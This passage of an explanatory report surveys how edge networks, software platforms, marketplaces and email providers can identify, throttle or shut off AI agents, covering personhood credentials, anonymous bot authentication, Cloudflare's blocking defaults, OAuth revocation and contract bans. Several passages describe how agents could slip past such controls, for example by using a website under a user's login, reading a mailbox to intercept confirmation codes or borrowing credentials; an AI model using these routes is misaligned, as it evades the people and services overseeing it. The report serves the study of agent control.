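Under a default-deny policy, which refuses any visitor without proof, people would also have to prove who or what they are. A site that admitted only signed requests would shut out human visitors, so it would need to accept a second kind of proof from them.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential certifying that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The credential relies on two things that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues judged AI could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and break advanced cryptography.

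A person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government office that checks tax numbers. Issuers could also use face scans or have members vouch for one another, as in existing systems described in *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study. The issuer gives the person a credential, which they keep on their own device. When a service requires proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without revealing it.

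The service can tie the credential to a pseudonym that works only there. This lets it check whether the person already has an account, and keep out someone it has banned, without learning who they are. The issuer cannot trace the visit, and services cannot link the person's pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power. They want each issuer to give a person at most one credential, because unlimited credentials would not limit deception. If a service accepts *k* issuers and allows *m* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *k* × *m* accounts, so an operator who wants *N* accounts needs credentials from at least *N* ÷ (*k* × *m*) people. With three issuers and one account per credential, 1,000 accounts would require credentials from at least 334 people.

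Device attestation gives a service evidence about a visitor's machine. The manufacturer places a secret key in a protected chip, which signs a statement that the device is genuine and, in some systems, that its software is unaltered. This can expose agents that run on simulated phones or rented servers, but an agent that works through its user's own laptop may pass because the laptop is genuine. Attestation also does not show whether one person is using several genuine devices. Adler and colleagues make this point about hardware security keys, which are not scarce enough to stop one person from using several.

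### Anonymous credentials with a limit

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies similar cryptography to agents so that a site can limit automated visitors without learning which is which. The agent first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company or charge it $100. The anchor then gives the agent a signed endorsement.

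On its first visit to a site, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement. The proof includes a code derived from the site's name and the current time window. If the agent uses the same endorsement twice at that site within the window, the code repeats and the site can detect the reuse. If the code is new, the site issues a credential good for a fixed number of requests, which the agent uses up as it browses.

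The site knows which anchor approved the agent but not which of the anchor's customers it is, so it cannot use the credential to keep a list of banned agents. If one agent malfunctions, the site can wait for that agent's allowance to run out or refuse everyone the anchor has endorsed, which is a serious drawback for a service that needs to stop a dangerous agent quickly. Rescorla and Barnes present this limitation as a deliberate tradeoff, since they want to make it hard for sites to discriminate against particular agents.

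Personhood credentials limit services less, because a service can ban a pseudonym. But to protect people from tracking, the credentials give each person an unrelated pseudonym at every service, so services cannot use them to warn each other about someone or refuse that person jointly.

Rescorla and Barnes call their scheme an early draft that has not had much security analysis. The IETF (2026) gave it 40 minutes at a working group meeting in July, the same amount of time it gave Meunier and Major's proposal.

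### Lending and selling credentials

A person who holds a valid credential can let an agent use it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit how often a credential can open accounts. People would verify themselves for money and hand the accounts to AI, much as people already earn a fraction of a cent for solving a CAPTCHA for a bot. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that put the existing market for fraudulent accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022.

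Limiting each credential to one account per service should raise the price its holder charges, because the holder can sell that account only once and would be left without one there after a ban. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication, so that a buyer cannot use one indefinitely. More frequent checks would make lending credentials harder, but they would also inconvenience people who don't lend theirs.

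These measures work against someone who needs hundreds of accounts, but they do very little against a person who gives their own account to their own agent. That person is entitled to the credential and doesn't have to buy it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service may struggle to notice when a user hands over an account after signing up. They suggest looking for signs such as round-the-clock activity, which means the service would again have to detect agents by their behaviour.

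A personhood credential is therefore better at limiting how many accounts one person controls than at keeping agents out. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could declare itself and use a credential to prove that it acts for a real person. If the agent caused harm that its owner failed to address, the service could suspend the owner's right to send agents. The credential would also make it harder for one owner to pass off a group of agents as independent. This could work even for an open-weight agent, provided that its owner wanted access enough to take part.

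### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

Honest agents could benefit from identity schemes, because a signature would give sites that now refuse all AI agents by name a reason to make exceptions. Adler and colleagues argue that without anonymous credentials, institutions overwhelmed by deceptive AI may demand legal names, which would be far worse for privacy.

Signatures can reduce privacy, because sites can recognize an agent that signs with the same key everywhere. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual and recommend keys that represent a company or a role. This suits a large operator whose many users share a key, but not someone who runs a single agent from home. Anonymous credentials largely solve the privacy problem, but they make refusal harder, as described above, and sites can still track visitors by their browser fingerprints.

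Requiring proof also shuts out people who cannot get it. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Adler and colleagues argue that several kinds of issuer should be available, and that exclusion is less likely if services ask for credentials only for additional features. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly suggests that a service could limit the rate of financial transactions by agents without an ID but should still allow them access.

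These replies are sensible, but they give up default-deny, because an undeclared agent can get in wherever a person without a credential can. A service can reduce the risk by asking for proof only where an agent could do serious harm, such as before a large payment or a mass mailing, and leaving its ordinary pages open. That seems the best compromise available, though it would not satisfy a publisher that wants to protect its ordinary pages.

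Optional proof may also become hard to avoid. Adler and colleagues expect that agents with trustworthy owners will choose to be verified, and that unverified agents will then come under suspicion. Honest owners who value anonymity would be suspected along with fraudsters.

The gatekeeper objection is about who decides which proofs count. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but criticises how Cloudflare uses them. To be recognised by Cloudflare, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, which puts new and specialised agents at a disadvantage. Agent Community calls for a neutral directory that does not depend on any one company.

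One reply is that Web Bot Auth itself needs no central registry, because anyone with a website can publish a key and any site can check it. The IETF also tells the working group, in its charter, to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the standard's effects on the openness of the web. Under Rescorla and Barnes's proposal, a site also cannot tell an anchor's customers apart, so it cannot favour some of them over others. But the anchor still decides whom to endorse, and Rescorla and Barnes think the system would work most simply with only a few anchors.

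The objection therefore applies less to the protocol than to how sites are likely to use it. A valid signature from an unknown address gives a site no reason to trust the agent, so somebody has to decide which addresses should get access. A large shop can decide for itself, but the owner of a small site will probably accept whatever list the edge network supplies.

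## What did Cloudflare's default blocking show?

Small-site owners who accept an edge network's list of trusted bots will probably accept its default settings too. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest edge networks, has changed its settings for AI traffic several times since 2024. The changes show that one company can alter the default rules for a great many websites. But Cloudflare has never blocked all agents across its network, and it seems to have dropped a plan to block them by default on some pages.

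### How one company filters for many sites

A site's owner joins Cloudflare by changing the domain's address records, so that requests for the site go to Cloudflare's servers first. For each request, a Cloudflare server can send a stored copy of the page, pass the request to the owner's server, or refuse it. The owner's settings determine which visitors it refuses.

Cloudflare also keeps a directory of known bots and sorts them into categories. An owner can block a whole category without knowing the names of the bots in it. When a new crawler appears, Cloudflare adds it to the category, so the owner doesn't have to do anything.

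*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) puts Cloudflare's share at more than 20% of web domains, and *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* puts it at nearly 20% of the internet. A share of domains is a rough guide to influence, because an abandoned blog counts as much as a large shop.

Defaults matter because many website owners never state a preference. According to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of figures Cloudflare published in 2025, only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. Of those, 7.8% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Some of the other owners presumably welcomed GPTBot, but some had probably never considered the question, and for them a default setting determines whether the crawler is blocked.

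### From a button to a default

In the summer of 2024, Cloudflare gave its customers a free one-click option to block AI crawlers. Fortune (2024) described it as useful but a "blunt instrument", because some sites wanted to let in certain crawlers under licensing deals or in the hope that a chatbot would cite them. More than a million customers had turned it on by July 2025.

The "Block AI bots" option covered fewer bots than its name suggests. Lee and Becker explain that it applied to crawlers used only to collect training data. Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots* lists some unverified bots that behave similarly as also covered. The option did not cover Googlebot, because Google also uses it to build its search index.

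In July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers by default. In practice, it began asking the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow the crawlers. Owners could change their answer at any time, and sites already on Cloudflare kept their existing settings.

Publishers had a commercial reason to welcome the change. They had long let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers. In June 2025, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it referred to a site, according to the same summary of Cloudflare's figures. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic.

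Cloudflare had its own interest in blocking crawlers by default. On the day it announced the default, it also began a trial of a system that let sites charge crawlers for each page, which would work only if crawlers couldn't take the pages for free. A year later, it replaced per-page charges with payments to publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer (PPC Land, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, 2026).

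The 2025 default therefore applied to known crawlers but not to agents that act for users, such as one that visits an online shop to buy running shoes.

### Search, Agent and Training

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare replaced the single option with three categories, which customers on every plan can control separately:

- **Search** covers bots that index a site so that they can answer questions about it later.
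- **Agent** covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time. It includes both fetchers, such as ChatGPT's, and browsing agents, such as Claude or Gemini operating the Chrome browser.
- **Training** covers crawlers that collect material to train or fine-tune a model.

For each category, an owner could allow the bots, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages where Cloudflare detected advertisements.

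A separate control for agents had become more useful because AI companies disagreed about whether robots.txt applies to agents. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped saying that ChatGPT's fetcher complies with robots.txt, arguing that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling. Two months later, Anthropic committed its own fetcher to following robots.txt. A site that wanted to block both fetchers could no longer rely on robots.txt.

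Lee and Becker also announced new defaults for domains that joined Cloudflare from 15 September onward. Cloudflare would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements but allow Search bots. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page.

Even this plan would have let agents do a lot. It did not apply to domains already on the network, and it covered only pages with advertisements, which checkout pages seldom have. Lee and Becker also put checkout actions in a separate category, Transact, which was not one of the three that every customer could control. A magazine could have blocked the shoe-buying agent from reading its review of the shoes, but the agent could still have bought them.

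### What took effect in September 2026

Cloudflare softened the plan before it began. Lee wrote in *Say it once* on 21 August that new customers would start with no blocks. Owners who said at sign-up that they earned money from ads would start with a setting that disallowed training. Lee mentioned no default block on agents for either group.

Cloudflare's planned default block on agents therefore seems never to have taken effect. Accounts of it conflict because some sources kept describing the July plan. PPC Land's August article still listed the plan as upcoming, and Cloudflare's documentation still described the July rules when the new settings arrived.

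| Date | Change | Sites it applied to | Agents acting for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | One-click block on AI crawlers | Those whose owners turned it on | Not covered |
| July 2025 | Question about AI crawlers at sign-up | New domains | Not covered |
| July 2026 | Separate controls for Search, Agent and Training | Any site, at the owner's choice | Owner can block them |
| Planned for September 2026 | Training and Agent blocked on pages with advertisements | New domains | Blocked on those pages |
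| Announced in August 2026 instead | No blocks, or training disallowed for sites that declare advertising income | New domains | No default block announced |

Cloudflare also backed away from a confrontation with the search companies. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. Under the July plan, a site that blocked training would have blocked all three crawlers and risked disappearing from search results.

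Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the arrangement that replaced the planned block on 15 September. A new option, Disallow AI Training, blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It still admits the three search companies' crawlers, which Cloudflare labels "Accountable", but adds a request to robots.txt that they not train on the site's pages. Site owners can shut out those crawlers too by choosing the stricter Block option, which did not previously apply to them.

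The new option combines an enforced block with a request. As Rijo points out, the search companies' crawlers still collect the page, so the site depends on those companies to honour its preference. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour such opt-outs. Microsoft does not expect to support the robots.txt rule until early 2027, but its crawler kept its access in the meantime.

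Cloudflare did ask for something in return. Lee had set four conditions for crawlers that combine search and training. Their operators must:

1. respect a no-training preference in robots.txt;
2. let sites opt out of AI summaries;
3. show owners which pages were made available for training, along with figures on search results;
4. show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's place in ordinary search results.

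PPC Land noted in August that no major operator yet offered the page-by-page reports in the third condition. Google had begun testing an opt-out from AI summaries in June, on the same day that the UK's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on the company, so that concession cannot be credited to Cloudflare alone.

The search companies had a strong position because websites need them. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training, while fewer than 1% blocked search. An agent company that brought shops a large share of their orders would probably be similarly hard to block, so refusing agents by default may be easier while they bring in little business.

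### Verified status and how a bot can lose it

Cloudflare can also act against an individual bot by removing it from its list of verified bots. To get a bot listed, an operator has to show which traffic is its own, for example by supplying its network addresses and the name the bot declares. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* gave grounds for removal that included traffic that did not match the bot's disclosed purpose and, for AI crawlers, ignoring a site's request in robots.txt to wait between visits.

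Until July 2026, Cloudflare's standard bot-blocking rules let verified bots through by default. Since then, a verified bot gets in only if the site's setting for its category allows it. Lee and Becker write that unverified bots are still blocked by default, but Cloudflare can block only the bots it recognises. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's free bot-blocking mode let even simple download scripts through.

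An operator that loses verified status may lose access to many sites at once. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", given Cloudflare's share of the web. A site can still write its own rule to admit a particular bot. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) introduced continuous checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site returns error code 429 ("too many requests").

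The best-known use of this sanction was against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused it of using undeclared crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare said this went against the expectation that crawlers be transparent and follow sites' directives. It removed Perplexity from the verified list and updated the rules it manages for customers with new ways to recognise Perplexity's crawling.

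Perplexity denied that it trains AI models, according to PPC Land. A site that objects only to training might still admit a service that reads its pages to answer a question and links back to them. Cloudflare's 2026 categories would let the site distinguish between training and answering questions, whereas the 2025 default treated AI crawlers as a single group.

Removing Perplexity from the list affected only its declared crawler. Cloudflare relied on the new detection rules to stop the crawlers that posed as a browser.

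Cloudflare also gathered the evidence in this case, judged it and imposed the penalty. This let it act quickly, but a wrongly accused operator could lose access to many sites on one company's judgement. That is a good reason to publish the evidence, as Cloudflare did.

### Refusing one user of an agent

Cloudflare's more recent tools are designed for narrower refusals. In early November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents. The next day, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argued that such agents hide the user from the website. The second post focuses on agents that run on a company's computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and discusses agents on the user's own machine separately.

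Thousands of people may reach a shop through the same agent service. If one of them commits fraud, a shop that can see only the service has to accept the fraud or refuse everyone who uses the service. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act against a single account using a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user of the service. They can also see which agents visit, and can block some of them only on pages with advertisements.

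A tool like this makes refusal much less costly to a shop, because the shop can keep serving the agent's other users. But the shop needs a reliable code for each user, and the agent's operator is best placed to provide it. An operator that wanted to protect an abusive customer could presumably give that customer a new code.

Bryan Becker, who wrote the second post, thinks that blocking agents outright has a limited future. Sites could once block an intermediary such as a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, and ask people to switch it off, but Becker argues that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". The post doesn't give agents' current share of traffic or estimate when they might become the majority. The argument also concerns ordinary business, where a site that refuses agents loses customers. A site that believed an agent was dangerous might accept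 that loss for a day.

Becker wants agents to be able to prove who they are and whom they work for. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies but has not named the members.

### Effects on crawler traffic

The evidence that Cloudflare's blocks reduced crawling is weak. The most striking figure is for Bytespider, the crawler run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Its traffic fell 71.45% year over year after the one-click block became available, according to the summary of Cloudflare's 2025 figures.

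Over much the same period, from May 2024 to May 2025, total crawler traffic rose by 18% and GPTBot's rose by 305%, according to Cloudflare. GPTBot was also a training crawler, so the block should have affected it as much as Bytespider. ByteDance may have decided to crawl less for reasons unrelated to the block.

By the end of September 2026, more than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare was automated, and AI agents were the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). These figures don't show that the blocks failed, because a crawler that gets an error code has still made a request and may make several more before giving up. Cloudflare is well placed to run a better test, comparing how many pages crawlers obtained before and after sites turned on the block, alongside similar sites that never did.

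If Cloudflare serves about 20% of web domains and 17% of its sites block training, then its training blocks cover roughly 3.4% of all domains, a large number for one company to reach. By the same figures, about five in six Cloudflare sites did not block training two years after the one-click option appeared.

Some site owners may choose not to block AI crawlers because blocking can reduce their traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Another estimate from the same research was a loss of 23.1% of monthly visits. The publishers' protection was also incomplete, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that measures AI traffic, found in 2026 that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that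 sites had disallowed. An enforced block should protect a site better, but it could reduce traffic just as much.

### A default compared with a block on every site

Cloudflare showed that one firm can change the default rule for websites across a large part of the web without a new law or the AI companies' consent. However, a new default spreads slowly because it applies only to sites that join after the change. To block all agents at once, the firm would have to change the rules of sites already on its network, including those whose owners have chosen to admit agents.

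The September 2026 change came closest to this. Cloudflare converted its existing customers' training blocks into the new robots.txt rule, which changed what the setting did on many established sites. But those owners had already decided to refuse training, and Cloudflare had announced in July that the treatment of search crawlers would change. Cloudflare has not tested how owners would react if it refused agents they wanted to serve.

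A sudden block would also carry a technical risk, because an error in a rule sent to every server can affect every site. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had a serious outage that began in a file used by its bot-management system and disrupted people's visits as well as bots'. A block on agents would rely on the same kind of system.

Cloudflare responded with an engineering programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took more than two quarters. Cloudflare reports that it has completed the work that would have prevented the outage, including tools for making configuration changes more safely. Companies often make such changes safer by applying them to a few servers first and checking the results before going further. This takes time, so a company that had to block a dangerous agent quickly would need to decide in advance how much checking it could skip.

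Even a perfect block would stop only the agents Cloudflare could recognise, and only on its customers' sites. Nearly four-fifths of web domains are outside its network.

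## What can software platforms and online marketplaces switch off?

A service that requires an account can refuse agents without help from an edge network, because it issues the logins and access tokens that the agents use. It can refuse agents most precisely when they connect through its official programming interface (API), the set of commands it offers to other programs. It has much less control over an agent that uses the ordinary website under a user's login.

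### Six ways to restrain an agent

| What the service does | Agent that uses the API | Agent that uses the website under its user's login |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels an access token | The agent loses access and the user keeps theirs | The agent usually has no token of its own |
| Disables the app for all customers | Every customer's copy of the agent loses access | There is no registered app to disable |
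| Limits the rate of requests | The agent slows down | The limit has to be loose enough for people |
| Blocks new sign-ups | The agent cannot gain new customers or accounts, but keeps those it has | The agent can still use its user's existing account |
| Asks a person to confirm risky actions | The agent has to wait for its user | The agent has to wait, unless it can confirm the action itself |
| Suspends the account | The agent and the customer both lose access | The agent and the customer both lose access |

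The mildest of these measures is to ask the user for confirmation. A marketplace could let an agent edit a seller's listings but ask the seller to approve any change to the bank account that receives their income. The request has to reach the seller by a route the agent cannot use. A fingerprint check on the seller's phone would probably work, but a code sent by email would not stop an agent that reads the seller's mailbox. A service also has to limit how often it asks, because people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

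Suspending a seller's account is the harshest measure. It cuts off the seller's income as well as their agent, so a marketplace has good reason to try other measures first.

### Cancelling one grant

Suppose a user lets an agent read and edit their files on a work platform that uses OAuth, a common standard for issuing access tokens. The user logs in on the platform's own page and approves the agent's request, and this approval is called a grant. The platform then gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with every request, and when that token expires, it uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again.

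Suppose also that the agent receives an hour-long access token at 10:00, and that the platform cancels the grant at 10:10:

1. The platform invalidates the refresh token, so the agent cannot obtain any more access tokens. The revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires platforms to support this.
2. The platform also invalidates the access token if it can, which the standard recommends but does not require. If the platform's servers look up every token with the issuer, the agent's next request fails.
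3. If the servers check tokens by themselves and the platform has no way to notify them, the agent can keep editing files until 11:00.

Cancelling only the access token may do little to stop an agent. The standard allows the platform to leave the refresh token valid, and if it does, the agent can use that token to request another access token.

Cancelling the grant does not reverse the agent's edits or delete any files it has copied elsewhere. The user can also approve the same agent again right away, unless the platform has blocked the app itself.

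### Disabling an app for every customer

When thousands of customers use the same agent, a platform can disable the registered app they all gave access to. In August 2025, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, disabled a chat app called Drift after detecting unusual activity that suggested someone had reached customers' data through the app.

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) records how the response grew. Salesforce and Salesloft, which publishes Drift, first invalidated the app's active tokens, and Drift was removed from Salesforce's app store. At 04:09 UTC on 28 August, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce, so customers could no longer use the two together. Later that day it announced that it had disabled every other Salesloft app. It restored the others on 7 September, after the security firm Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs,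 but kept Drift disabled.

That November, Salesforce also revoked all tokens for apps from the software company Gainsight and temporarily removed the apps from its app store, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Salesforce was responding to suspected intruders in both cases, not enforcing a rule against AI agents. But the same switch would work on any agent that customers had connected as an app, whichever model it used. Using it broadly can also disrupt customers, who went about ten days without Salesloft's other apps in the Drift case.

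### The same agent at the website

An agent that connects as an app has its own name and token, whereas a browsing agent shares its user's login. The platform can end the browsing agent's session, but the agent can return when the user logs in again, or sooner if it has the password. To keep the agent out, the platform has to recognise it by its behaviour or suspend the user.

Strict API rules may therefore lead agents to use the website instead. An agent that can read only a few messages a minute through a messaging service's API could open the service in a browser, where that limit doesn't apply. Operating the page is slow and clumsy, but an agent that only summarises one person's messages each morning doesn't need much speed.

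Agents that use an API can also be hard to separate from customers. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), by the software user group ASUG, reports that bots increasingly reach SAP's protected interfaces with valid credentials. If a company gives an agent the credentials of its payroll program, SAP cannot cancel those credentials without also cutting off the payroll program.

### Slack's limit on new apps

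Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, restricted outside apps mainly by slowing them down. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) set out new limits on 29 May 2025 for apps that companies sell outside Slack's app store, the Marketplace. Such an app can use each of two commands for reading conversations only once a minute, and each request returns at most 15 messages.

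An app that a customer builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute, each for up to 1,000 messages. An unlisted commercial app would need more than two days to read as many messages as the customer's app can read in one minute.

Slack applied the limits immediately to new apps and new installations but exempted existing installations. This comes close to blocking new sign-ups for apps that read whole conversations, unless the app passes the free Marketplace review. Slack said it wanted to stop unvetted apps from extracting large amounts of sensitive conversation.

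Slack also changed its terms to prohibit bulk export, lasting copies, and the use of API data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Many customers had relied on apps that stored and indexed their messages, a practice the new terms prohibit.

Yet on the same day, Slack also announced two ways for agents to connect to its data in *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025): a search interface and support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. The search interface lets an approved app look up messages as needed without storing them. In October, Slack (2025) moved this interface into limited release and clarified that an app's maker is not responsible for violations by the app's users.

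### SAP's approved routes

SAP, whose software large companies use for accounting, purchasing and other central tasks, published a policy on 27 April 2026 that names AI agents directly. SAP (2026) bars customers from connecting its APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except by routes it has endorsed. Customers may not get around this rule with a proxy or their own code. SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rule.

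SAP has enforced the policy more gently than this suggests. In slides for a customer webinar, SAP (2026) promised to discuss a customer's use before restricting it, with "no automatic blocks or penalty models". According to ASUG, Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, said in the webinar that the company had throttled some customers because the growing load could slow its systems for others. Agents that lack context often work by trial and error, so they make many more calls.

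By July, SAP had put a technical block on only one interface, ODP-RFC. It did so because customers were using the interface to extract data in bulk. A security patch released on 9 June blocks the prohibited calls once a customer installs it. Customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026 while they switch to another method. The block shows that SAP can close an interface, but not that it has shut out agents.

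Accounts conflict on what outside agents may still do. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* concluded from an interview with an SAP executive that outside agents had to work through Joule, SAP's own assistant. According to SAP's slides, customers can use any company's AI platform if it connects by an endorsed route. One route passes tasks to Joule, and another is a gateway that turns existing APIs into tools for agents. ASUG adds that customers may run a different gateway at their own risk.

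By October, SAP had become more welcoming, at least in how it described the policy. Its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, promised "full interoperability" with other companies' agents through a separate agent gateway (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*).

The gateway for tools gives each agent its own limited credentials, so a company could cut off a faulty purchasing agent without stopping payroll. An agent that uses a person's login bypasses this control, just as it bypasses Slack's limits.

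### Contract terms at eBay and Amazon

eBay added shopping agents to its user agreement in an update that took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the old and new wording. eBay had already banned robots and "other automated means" from its services without its express permission. The new version specifies that the ban includes buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders "without human review".

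The ban covers all automated access, so an agent needs eBay's permission even if its user approves each purchase, though the last phrase might suggest otherwise. eBay described the change as a clarification.

Like other terms of service, the clause does not itself block an order. Morton wrote before the clause took effect and so could not report its results.

Amazon has written similar rules into its contract with sellers. Any agent using Amazon's services must identify itself as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop using them if Amazon asks. The rules took effect on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*.

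Amazon's rule about ceasing access relies on someone other than Amazon to stop the agent. A seller who depends on Amazon for their income will probably comply, but a fraudster who controls a hijacked seller account has no reason to, so Amazon itself would have to suspend the account or block the agent.

### Agents that open their own accounts

Other companies are making it easier for agents to become customers. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, buy domains and put new websites online. It designed the process with the payment company Stripe, whose Projects service connects agents to many software suppliers.

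The user logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and chooses, for example, a domain from Cloudflare. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user does not have one. The agent then receives an API token and can start work. If the user already has a Cloudflare account, they go through an ordinary OAuth approval instead.

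A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service but doesn't have to do anything else unless something is missing, such as a payment method. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the user's card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one supplier.

Prisma, a database company that takes part in Stripe Projects, says it rejects any upgrade that would exceed the user's cap, before making any changes, and counts charges for extra usage towards the same cap.

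The $100 monthly cap protects the user from a large bill, but it protects other people much less. It applies to each supplier separately, so an agent using ten suppliers could spend up to $1,000 a month. A fraudulent website also costs very little to run, and $100 is enough to buy several cheap domains.

This arrangement still gives companies more ways to refuse an agent than they have when it borrows its user's login. Cloudflare can cancel the agent's API token or suspend the account. Stripe could presumably stop issuing payment tokens for that user, blocking new purchases from every supplier in the catalogue. Stripe might not be able to shut down websites the agent had already put online, in which case each hosting company would have to do that itself.

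Stripe is also only the first company to vouch for its users in this way, and Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to do the same. A user banned by one platform might find another that would still vouch for them, so the checks would be only as good as those of the least careful platform.

### Why companies refuse agents or court them

Companies have sound technical reasons for some refusals. Agents can send far more requests than people do, and the platform has to pay for the computers that answer them. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, defended throttling on these grounds, saying SAP had to slow an API that received millions of calls. Slack's worry about bulk extraction also seems reasonable, because users discuss so much confidential business there.

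The same rules can protect a company's own products. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that SAP's policy directs customers towards a line of SAP products, and it warns of a steep price rise in 2027. SAP replies that it does not require customers to buy a particular product. SAP could have both technical and commercial motives, since a gateway can protect its systems and bring in revenue.

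Marketplaces have another reason to refuse agents, because they earn money from how people shop. Mingas (2026) reports in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* that eBay wanted to preserve human buyers' experience and keep uncontrolled bots from harming its revenue. A person searching eBay for shoes may notice a promoted listing or buy a second item, but an agent told to find the cheapest pair will probably do neither.

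Amazon restricts other companies' shopping agents but has tested its own, Buy For Me, which offers goods from other merchants' websites through the Amazon app. Morton reports that some small businesses complained that Amazon was using their product data without consent.

A company that sells computing has much more to gain from agents. Lu and Wang (2026) write for Cloudflare in *Building the agentic cloud* that if even a fraction of the world's office workers each ran a few agents, they would need capacity for tens of millions of simultaneous sessions. Cloudflare wants to sell that capacity, so an agent that chooses a host, opens an account and starts paying within minutes is a valuable customer.

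Cloudflare sells website owners tools for refusing agents, and it also sells hosting, domains and email to the people who run agents. It has also introduced API tokens that automated scanners can recognise, so that it can revoke them if they leak.

Because of these incentives, existing refusals don't reliably show what platforms would do about a dangerous agent. eBay may refuse a harmless shopping agent because it threatens eBay's advertising income. A hosting company may be slow to suspend a harmful agent that pays its bills. Salesforce disabled apps that its customers relied on, but it did so because those customers' data was under threat. A platform would have a weaker commercial reason to act against an agent that used its service to harm people elsewhere.

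## What can email providers refuse?

An email usually passes through two providers, and either can stop it. The sender's provider can limit or close the account an agent writes from, much as other platforms can. The recipient's provider can reject the message or put it in the spam folder, and it has a direct reason to do so because its own users receive the unwanted mail.

Both providers mostly check whether a sender is known and well behaved, not whether it is human. These checks therefore apply to an agent built on any model, but an agent that sends modest amounts of mail from an account in good standing passes them.

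### From one mailbox to another

Suppose the shoe-buying agent emails the neighbour from the user's Gmail account, and the neighbour uses a different provider. Gmail first checks how much the account has sent recently. According to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, a personal account can send 500 emails a day, and anyone who exceeds that must wait between 1 and 24 hours before sending again. The limit works out to about one email every three minutes around the clock, so an agent handling one person's correspondence will seldom reach it.

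Google allows paid business accounts 2,000 messages a day and trial accounts 500. A new customer's limit rises only after they have paid at least $100, and the increase can take another 75 days. So an agent cannot open a business account and send thousands of messages from it the same day.

When Gmail's server connects to the neighbour's provider, that provider sees the server's network address and can look it up in a blocklist, a list of addresses that have sent unwanted mail or should not be sending mail at all.

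The provider then uses three standards to check which domain the message came from. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain, and the provider checks that the connecting server is on it. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message, and the provider checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.

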